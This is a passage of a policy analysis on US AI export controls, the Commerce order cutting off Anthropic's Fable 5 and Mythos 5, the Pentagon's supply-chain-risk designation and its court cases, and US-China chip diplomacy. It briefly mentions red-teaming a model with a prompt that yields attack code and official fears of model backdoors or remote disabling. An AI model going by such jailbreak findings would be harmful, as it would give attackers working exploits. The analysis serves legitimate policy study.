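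There is good evidence that American chips matter to Chinese AI. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centers abroad and another 7 percent through smuggling. These are one think tank's estimates of activity that participants prefer to hide. If they are even roughly right, renting mattered more than smuggling, and the fight over the H200 was about only one of several routes to computing power.

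### Foreign staff at the labs

The labs' best-documented success in blocking a rule on their models concerned their own employees. Officials considered including a ban on foreign staff in Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models but dropped it after companies objected, according to a report by The Information cited by Homeland Security Newswire. This evidence is secondhand, and it can't be checked against the order's text, which doesn't include what the drafters removed.

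The industry had persuaded the drafters of the signed document, but ten days after the signing a different department, Commerce, sent Anthropic a letter that shut out the company's foreign employees anyway.

A presidential memorandum on national security had pointed the opposite way about a week before the letter. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their best models, and it listed help with vetting staff as one option, which implies that some foreign researchers will keep their access. The article in Homeland Security Newswire recommends publishing a framework for judging people in sensitive roles by the risk they pose. Companies would then know whom they could hire, and the government could still exclude someone it suspected.

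The Commerce Department lifted the June controls without settling how it would treat future models. Companies are not the only ones lobbying. In October 2026 a conservative group called Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The labs need foreign researchers, while part of the president's movement wants fewer of them, so the next version of the controls could depend on immigration politics as much as on security.

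### Foreign customers and Chinese models

Nvidia reports its licensed sales to China separately, so outsiders can see what a restriction costs it. There seems to be no reliable public figure for what US model developers earn abroad, so the evidence of what foreign customers are worth to them is indirect. At a G7 lunch in June attended by the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned about the American "switch" and said that using it would damage American AI companies too. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) warns international companies that losing the newest American models is a real operational risk, since some now depend on them for essential work. A customer that has heard this warning may pay for a second supplier even if it is never cut off again.

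Technology companies had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, but in June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Chinese models raise the commercial cost of a US restriction because they are cheap and anyone can download them. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. That share is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The same article reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads and were the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

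None of these numbers measures the whole market. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI, or through its usual cloud provider, does not appear in OpenRouter's count. OpenRouter also counts tokens rather than spending, and cheap models attract high-volume work. Download counts can include many downloads of the same model by one automated system, and counts of derivative models may include hobbyists' experiments. The figures do show that many developers who can choose freely now choose Chinese models, and these developers can switch most easily when Washington cuts off an American one.

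The further Chinese models trail the frontier, the more a foreign user loses by switching to them. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. A coding leaderboard is weak evidence of overall ability, but many customers pay for coding work.

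These gaps also limit how much a restriction can improve security. If Chinese developers publish a model of similar ability six to eight months later, a US ban keeps that ability out of foreign hands for about that long. CAISI's estimates describe general ability, and the lag in hacking ability could be shorter or longer. Officials can fairly argue that a few months matter a great deal to people repairing software. That is a good reason for a short delay while defenders prepare, but a weak one for a long ban, which would keep driving customers away after the protection ended.

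Chip export rules that are looser or easier to evade help Chinese labs build better open models, which leaves Washington with less to gain from restricting American ones. Allowing chip sales to China while restricting American models therefore partly undermines the restrictions. A recent study reported by The Indian Express found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese open models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed them to buy. If the finding is right, part of the competition that American labs now face came from hardware that got past the export controls.

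Governments that pay for national models must also choose what to build them on. Singapore switched its main model to a Qwen base, while American models underlie more than a third of the national projects that start from an open model, National Law Review reports. The June order covered none of those open models, but it gave the backers of every such project a reason to ask how long they would have access to American models.

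### Promoting exports while restricting them

The US Commerce Department both restricts AI exports and helps companies sell AI abroad. It launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted American chips and models in place around the world before China could export its own in quantity, as MeriTalk's *Commerce Launches AI Export Drive to Globalize US Tech Stack* reports.

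Companies join the American AI Exports Program by forming a consortium that can supply everything a foreign buyer needs, from chips and data systems to models, security and finished applications. The Commerce Secretary selects the consortia after consulting other departments. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that each proposal must name at least one target country or region and the foreign competition there, and that a proposal is stronger if buyers there are really choosing between American and Chinese technology. Selected consortia receive benefits that include priority in export license reviews, access to federal credit and help from US diplomats, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

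On 11 June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The next day, Commerce sent Anthropic the June letter.

The US government nevertheless kept promoting AI exports. In August the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The Commerce Department is also setting up what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for exporting the technology.

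On 15 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would soon name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reported plans include faster approval of export licenses, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

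Commerce's announcement the next day was a little different from the Journal's story. It approved 33 consortia and promised to take applications for smaller, custom groups from 30 November, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The consortia may be what the Journal was describing, or the list of champions may be a separate plan. If Anthropic becomes a champion, it will have gone from a worldwide export ban to official sponsorship in about five months.

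Commerce made that announcement within a day of releasing the rule on remote access to chips, which added license requirements for five countries. Priority in license reviews matters little if few sales need a license, and the new rule required licenses for more sales. A chip seller inside an approved consortium can expect its application to be reviewed before that of a smaller competitor outside it. Large companies may therefore object less to tighter rules than their public complaints suggest, though no evidence shows that any of them asked for the rule for this reason.

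The advantage is limited because approval under the program does not guarantee a license, a loan or an order, as the Hong Kong site unwire.hk notes in *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場* (2026). Approval also would not protect a consortium from another letter like the one in June, and a foreign buyer that remembers that letter may give the sales pitch less weight.

### Evidence from interested parties

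Officials who write access rules get much of their information from companies that can make or lose money from the government's decisions. A competitor has the skill and the incentive to look for flaws in a rival's model, a chip supplier knows who its customers are, and an investor may see results that the public does not. Amazon, for example, could lose money from a ban on Fable 5, which it sold, but misuse of the model could also damage its reputation.

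A company that stands to gain from a security finding can still be right. If it reports a prompt that makes a model write attack code, another laboratory can try the prompt. The company's motives are more likely to affect which findings it reports, when it reports them and what it leaves out. For example, it may test only a rival's model and not mention that its own fails in the same way. Officials can check for this by repeating the test on several models, including the company's own. The source's motive deserves more weight when nobody can repeat the test, as with a claim that a foreign spy agency already has access to a model.

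Teter's interview shows how complicated motives can be. When lawmakers asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the US government about Megaspeed as a favor to Alice Huang, he replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). But Teter also said he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. A critic of Nvidia's controls leads the committee that selected these remarks. In *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement issued the same day, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China accused Teter of "alarming cluelessness" about Chinese espionage.

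The witness's answer about Huang's motives is weak evidence, because he had a grievance and was speculating about his employer, and because politicians with a cause chose what to publish. His statements about meetings and documents are much stronger evidence, because other people attended the meetings and kept records.

### Influence on the record and influence inferred from timing

In early 2026 Commerce sent Nvidia its proposed conditions on H200 sales, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments. The Chinese companies sent edits, and Teter joined a call with US agencies at Kessler's request to explain their position. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) takes this account from the committee's summary.

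Commerce did not deny it. A spokesperson said that agencies had long discussed proposed conditions with license applicants and that the result protected national security. Such discussions are a normal part of licensing, since officials who never consult applicants may write conditions that nobody can follow. But in this case, the comments came from the buyers the conditions were supposed to restrain, which is unusual. The record proves that these buyers had a channel to the officials, but it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of their edits.

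Huang's lobbying is also on the record, and the H20 and H200 decisions went his way. But his close relationship with the president did not get him everything he asked for. The administration never agreed to his request to sell the more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Diplomacy may also explain part of what he got. The H200 decision followed a meeting with Xi, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade talks. The record looks much the same whether an official loosens a chip rule to please Xi or to please Nvidia.

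Money can also influence officials without anyone asking for a particular rule. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025), an unnamed administration official says Trump's interest in AI grew when he saw how much its companies could invest. This may help explain why their chief executives get a hearing so easily, but it does not help predict a particular decision.

Much of the other commentary infers causes from timing alone. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the November rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The rule came out days after he resigned, but Commerce had promised it for September. The Republicans had also just lost Congress, which strengthened those who wanted tighter controls. The scandal may have hurried the rule or made some of its terms stricter. An analyst who attributes the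 whole rule to the scandal will expect controls to loosen once press coverage fades, and may be wrong.

Analysts could make the same mistake about Nvidia's halt in shipments. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, said that "the timing says quite a lot", but conceded that nobody outside knew the reason. The scandal may explain the halt, but so may China's reluctance to take the chips. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept them even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Huang's return might restart the trade if the scandal caused the halt, but if Beijing's refusal caused it, the chips would stay in Hong Kong even if Nvidia had its license, its old chief executive and the president's support.

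## What courts and Congress can stop or settle

A company that cannot persuade officials to change an access rule can ask a court to strike it down or ask Congress to change the law behind it. In June 2026 an American customer of Anthropic challenged the order that had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, but dropped the case before any judge ruled. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over a ban on its models in defense work, and by the end of September two federal courts had issued conflicting rulings on it. A bill that would have settled the main legal question behind the June order was before Congress all year but had not passed by mid-November.

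### The legal grounds of the June letter

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a person that specific exports of an item need a license because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

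Section 4817 allows Commerce to act by notifying a single company, so it was allowed to use a letter. But the section covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and the June order had no interagency review. Commerce could answer that the law requires a review of the technology, not of each order, and that this review came earlier, but in a lawsuit it would have had to show when the review took place.

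Lutnick applied section 744.22(b) to every foreign person, although the regulation lists particular countries. The government's best reply relies on the word "diversion", which describes goods that reach a forbidden user through a permitted one. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Canada under a false name, so a rule that covered only China would miss him. That risk is real, but almost any online service could be diverted in this way. If the risk justifies a worldwide license requirement, the list of countries hardly limits BIS.

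### Does a person who queries a model receive an export?

Both provisions control exports, so the letter depended on treating remote use of a model as an export. BIS had advised companies in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export. The opinions covered rented computing power (2009), the foreign staff who keep such a service running (2011), and software that customers use online (2014). BIS's position was that a provider exports nothing if the customer receives neither source code nor technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, and that BIS still had them on its website after it sent the letter.

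An advisory opinion answers one company's question about one set of facts, and BIS can change its position. The agency also wrote these opinions about a different kind of software. Unlike an online accounting program, Mythos without safeguards might give a customer working attack code. US rules already control some technology for developing intrusion software. That supports Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a particular answer can be controlled technology, but it does not extend the theory to harmless answers.

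The government also has to say what kind of item a model is. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary (the regulations use "required") for the development, production or use of some other item. A blueprint for a jet engine fits easily, because the engine is the other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify the items for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary. If Commerce meant that the models themselves were technology, it was treating an AI model that way for the first time, since even the AI Diffusion Rule controlled only the weights. The definition in the regulations does include the word "models", but BIS had put it there by 1996, well before large language models existed.

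A government lawyer would probably avoid that argument. Section 744.22(b) applies to "any item subject to the EAR", which includes software as well as technology. Commerce could therefore classify the model as software without relying on the definition of technology, though it would still need an export.

Commerce may have had a better provision in Section 744.6 of the regulations, which restricts how Americans may support military-intelligence users in certain countries, even through services that involve no export. It would fit an order that told Anthropic not to serve Chinese or Russian intelligence, but not one covering a Canadian programmer. Officials therefore had a choice between a narrow order that was legally sound but would have achieved little and a broad one that stretched the law.

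Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary holding category of the control list, once it has identified the technical features that worry it. Every developer could then see the threshold. The November rule did not do this.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the Bureau of Industry and Security regulate remote access to items subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The House passed a version in January 2026, and the Senate has until this Congress ends in early January 2027 to pass it.

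Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence against the June letter. Congress would have little reason to grant a power that BIS already had, and BIS itself supported the bill. The government can reasonably reply that legislators often pass laws to remove doubt, and that the Supreme Court has warned against reading much into a bill that Congress has not enacted, because members may ignore a bill for many reasons. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad, so the bill is weaker evidence of what Congress believed the law on AI models to be.

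The November rule on remote access to chips largely avoids the question. BIS attached the license requirement to the supply of the chip, which does cross a border, and used the data center's customers as the reason to require it. The duty on operators whose chips are already in place is harder to defend on that basis. The June letter involved no shipment, because the models stayed on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners.

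If Congress passes the bill, lawyers will argue that BIS must have lacked the power in June, but BIS would have it from then on. That would make the next order easier to defend, so the bill would not protect foreign customers from another sudden cut-off.

Congress has few quick ways to undo an order. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can overturn a regulation by a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the president can veto it. The act also excludes rules that apply to a particular company, so it probably doesn't cover a letter like the one to Anthropic. The new Democratic majority is more likely to want tighter chip rules than to vote against the November rule.

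### How little of an export decision a court can review

People who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, badly explained or contrary to law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the APA's provisions for such review.

A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials acted entirely outside their powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese yarn maker that Commerce had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The court was willing to hear the argument but required the company to show that Commerce had plainly violated a specific and clear limit in the statute, which the company could not do.

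The *ultra vires* standard weakens most of the objections to the June letter. Under the APA, an agency that drops a position it has held since 2009 normally has to acknowledge the change and give reasons, and Lutnick's letter would have been vulnerable on that ground alone. Under the *ultra vires* standard, a challenger has to show that the statute forbids what the agency did, so a surprising reading of "export" is not enough. The missing interagency process may be the strongest ground for such a challenge. A court could therefore have left the letter in force even if Mayer Brown is right that it was without precedent.

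### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for attorneys. It built its product with Fable 5, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, eleven days after the letter, Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement in the meantime. It claimed the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

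Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The exemption would have been an immediate obstacle to the APA claim. The emergency powers claim also fit poorly, because the letter, as Mayer Brown describes it, did not rely on that law. That left the claim under the Export Control Reform Act, which would have had to meet the demanding *ultra vires* standard.

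Anthropic, which had received the letter and lost the most, did not join the case. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was negotiating with the same officials at the time, and a lawsuit might have done it more harm than good. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had less to lose. He said he sued because the order set a dangerous precedent, and he asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

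Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed suit. By 7 July Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge considered whether querying a model is an export, so the question remains as open as it was on 12 June.

Legion would have struggled to keep its case in court, because federal courts decide only live disputes and a case becomes moot once the plaintiff has what it asked for. The U.S. government (2026) relied on this principle in an unrelated case that July, citing a 2020 Supreme Court decision about New York City's gun rules. The city had loosened the challenged rule while that case was pending, and the Court declined to decide whether the old version had been lawful.

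There are exceptions. A defendant usually cannot end a case just by stopping the conduct if it remains free to start again, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement. Courts will also sometimes decide a dispute that is bound to end before a judge can reach it and is likely to recur between the same parties. An 18-day order is short enough, but Legion would have found recurrence harder to prove, because Commerce had no quarrel with it and the next order might concern a model that Legion did not use.

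A future plaintiff might also choose a different court. Appeals from the district court in Washington go to the D.C. Circuit, which decided Changji Esquel's case and has since sided with the government against Anthropic. A company based in San Jose could probably have sued in California.

### The Pentagon bans Anthropic

Anthropic's lawsuits concern a different kind of access rule, which stops the government and its contractors from using a model. They began after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

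On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to defense. The formal designations, dated 3 March, were narrower and covered defense work.

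Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010 and protects the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to agencies generally. Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under section 4713, so on 9 March Anthropic had to file two cases, one there and one in San Francisco.

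In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. She delayed its effect for seven days to give the government time to appeal (Kapoor, 2026, *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

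In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government even if it won. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the burden of telling the military how to buy AI during a war. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult", left them undecided and put the case on a fast schedule.

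At that stage, this did not contradict Lin's ruling, though many readers thought it did. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the test for a stay resembles the test for a preliminary injunction but is stricter when a company wants to halt a final agency decision. Lin had also found that Anthropic was likely to win, a question the appeals judges had not considered.

### Two statutes and two readings of the same dispute

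Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly everything. She found that the government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memorandum, written after the two social media announcements. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, wrote it. He had warned of "backdoors" and of a company that might disable its model in the middle of an operation. But the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach or alter a model after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left distrust, which Lin traced to Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic about a contract on 4 March, a day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here".

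The only claim Anthropic lost outright was that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. A challenger to an export order would have to lead with a related claim, that the order was *ultra vires*. Lin's ruling on the president's directive does not govern export cases, but it shows that such a claim can fail even when the plaintiff wins almost everything else.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rejected all of Anthropic's challenges.

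Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that an American company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. Section 4713 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", coming after those terms, must also imply bad intent. The majority disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the judges reasoned that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

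Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her view that under the ruling a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries. Her objection is strong because every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading would seem to make each of them a potential supply-chain risk. The majority answered that the Pentagon had specific grounds for doubt, since Claude had refused some government requests and the Pentagon and Anthropic had recently argued over its use in an operation abroad.

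The courts disagreed about free speech even though they judged the same dispute in the same weeks, and the wording of the statutes cannot explain why. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Part of the difference may come from what each court was reviewing. Lin's review included posts by the president and Hegseth, which used the phrases "arrogance" and "Leftwing nut jobs" and described a boycott far wider than any statute allowed. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal determination, which covered only the Pentagon's own purchases and contractors' work for it. Even so, the two accounts of the motive are hard to reconcile, and one of the courts is probably wrong.

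The courts also differed on urgency. Section 4713 lets an agency act first and hear the company afterwards if national security is at stake. The D.C. Circuit accepted that national security was at stake and pointed to the war with Iran that began within days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin applied the Constitution's guarantee of due process and found that the government had shown no urgency that excused it from hearing Anthropic first. The Pentagon had, after all, planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

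The September ruling gives the government a second way to pressure a developer, alongside export letters. In March the Pentagon penalized Anthropic because its restrictions on Claude were too strict. In June Commerce shut down two Anthropic models because their safeguards were too easy to bypass. These positions are consistent in principle, since a government can want an unrestricted model for its own forces and a restricted one for everyone else, but they make it hard for a developer to choose one set of safeguards and expect officials to accept it.

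### What a late win restores

Anthropic's victory in California did not lift every restriction, because the separate FASCSA designation stayed in force. Contractors on defense work may have to find out where they use Claude, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises them to treat the designation as an active requirement. Lin's ruling in California matters much more for work unrelated to the Pentagon, because it removed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott.

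Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic filed, which is quick for a federal court, and it took effect a week later. One of Anthropic's partners, whose contract with the company was worth millions of dollars a year, had already moved to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers had written to Anthropic in alarm. The injunction could restore the legal position of 27 February, but it could not make that partner switch back, and it expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers.

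The size of Anthropic's losses is disputed. The company claimed that the ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In April, the D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that the refusal had won the company new users. The court saw no way for Anthropic to recover any losses from the government.

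Even on a fast schedule, the case in Washington took 200 days from filing to judgment. On 5 March the Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. If the offices met that deadline, Claude was gone more than three weeks before the judges ruled, and a win for Anthropic would have come too late to keep it in place.

An order as short as the one in June ends before any of these cases could stop it. If Legion had sued on the first day and a judge had moved as fast as Lin did, the injunction would have taken effect on day 24, six days after Lutnick withdrew the order. Litigation can matter more for a ban that officials mean to keep, and it may affect how they write the next letter, since a pending case forces them to prepare a legal defense. Legion's suit may have added a little to the pressure on Commerce in June, though nothing in the record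 shows that it did.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If the full court takes the case and Anthropic wins, contractors could use Claude on defense work again, but the Pentagon could still buy its AI from someone else.

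## How China, Europe and other governments change their own rules

Foreign governments took no part in the American lawsuits, but when Washington changes an access rule, they can impose their own restrictions in return, bargain for a change, or spend money to depend less on American technology. China has tried all three. Allied governments have mostly spent money, although the European Union also gained a power of its own over AI models in August 2026.

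### China's reply to the November rule

On 17 November China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the new US rule on remote access to chips and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen.

*China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* (The Business Times) reports that Beijing placed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their components on 30 November, citing national security. This may have been the promised countermeasure, but the only evidence is the timing. A few days earlier, Washington had announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and warned that it could double the rate if trade talks collapsed. Chinese officials could also have drafted the controls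 well before either event.

An analyst who took the ministry's warning seriously would have correctly expected a Chinese restriction, but might have wrongly expected it to cover AI models. Published model weights give Beijing almost no leverage because foreign users already have copies, whereas American factories need a continuing supply of robots and rare earths.

Within hours of the robot controls, three parts of the US government issued a non-binding advisory warning companies about the risks of doing business in China. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that the Chinese ministry responded the next day with a list of American measures. The list included the remote-access rule, which the ministry called an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and interfere in China's cooperation with other countries. It also included proposed limits on American investment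 in China, and Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which the ministry said had no factual basis.

### China's rules on models, services and chips

China's published rules on AI models are older than most American ones. Under its *Interim Measures* of 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. American developers also turn customers away, as Anthropic does with users in China. Most people in China would still have no lawful way to use Claude if only Beijing dropped its requirements or only Anthropic changed its policy.

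Since 2020 a Chinese list of controlled technologies has required a license to export certain AI techniques, such as personalized recommendation, but Chinese developers have kept publishing their best models. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI promised in July 2026 to release the weights of Kimi K3, according to National Law Review. Beijing could add model weights to the list, though that would affect only future models. It has little reason to while free models win foreign users for Chinese companies that are still catching up. Officials might change their minds if a Chinese model took a clear lead, or if one showed hacking abilities that alarmed them as Mythos alarmed Washington.

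How China restricts purchases of American chips is less clear, because the evidence for limits on Nvidia's H200 comes from press reports and American officials rather than a published Chinese regulation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies "try to build out their own chip stack", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. His remark suggests that the companies do not want the chips, but Reuters had reported that Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, which would mean that some companies want them and cannot get them. The difference matters to forecasters because officials can reverse an unpublished instruction in a day, while companies that have rebuilt their systems around Huawei's chips would take much longer to switch back.

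### A truce that ends on 10 January

Some American rules change on dates set in talks with China. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule for two months, until 10 January 2027. The trade truce between the two countries ends on the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The suspension was part of the original 2025 bargain, so its future probably depends on whether the truce survives.

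Summits also affect timing, but less reliably. On 16 November Trump told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." US media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, and Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department. But Commerce had just released the remote-access rule, so an analyst would have been wrong to assume that Washington would hold back every new restriction until after the summit.

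Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting left them out. But he told Fox News that week that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something that shows results. If he is right, the next summit, expected at the G20 meeting in Miami in December, could go well without changing the chip rules.

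The truce itself is less secure. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published before the tariff plan and the robot controls, reported that analysts expected the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington to test it.

### The US-China dialogue on AI

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

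Bessent's Treasury leads the White House review of frontier models and helped write the November chip rule, so Bessent is negotiating with Beijing on AI risk while also helping to decide what it may buy. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

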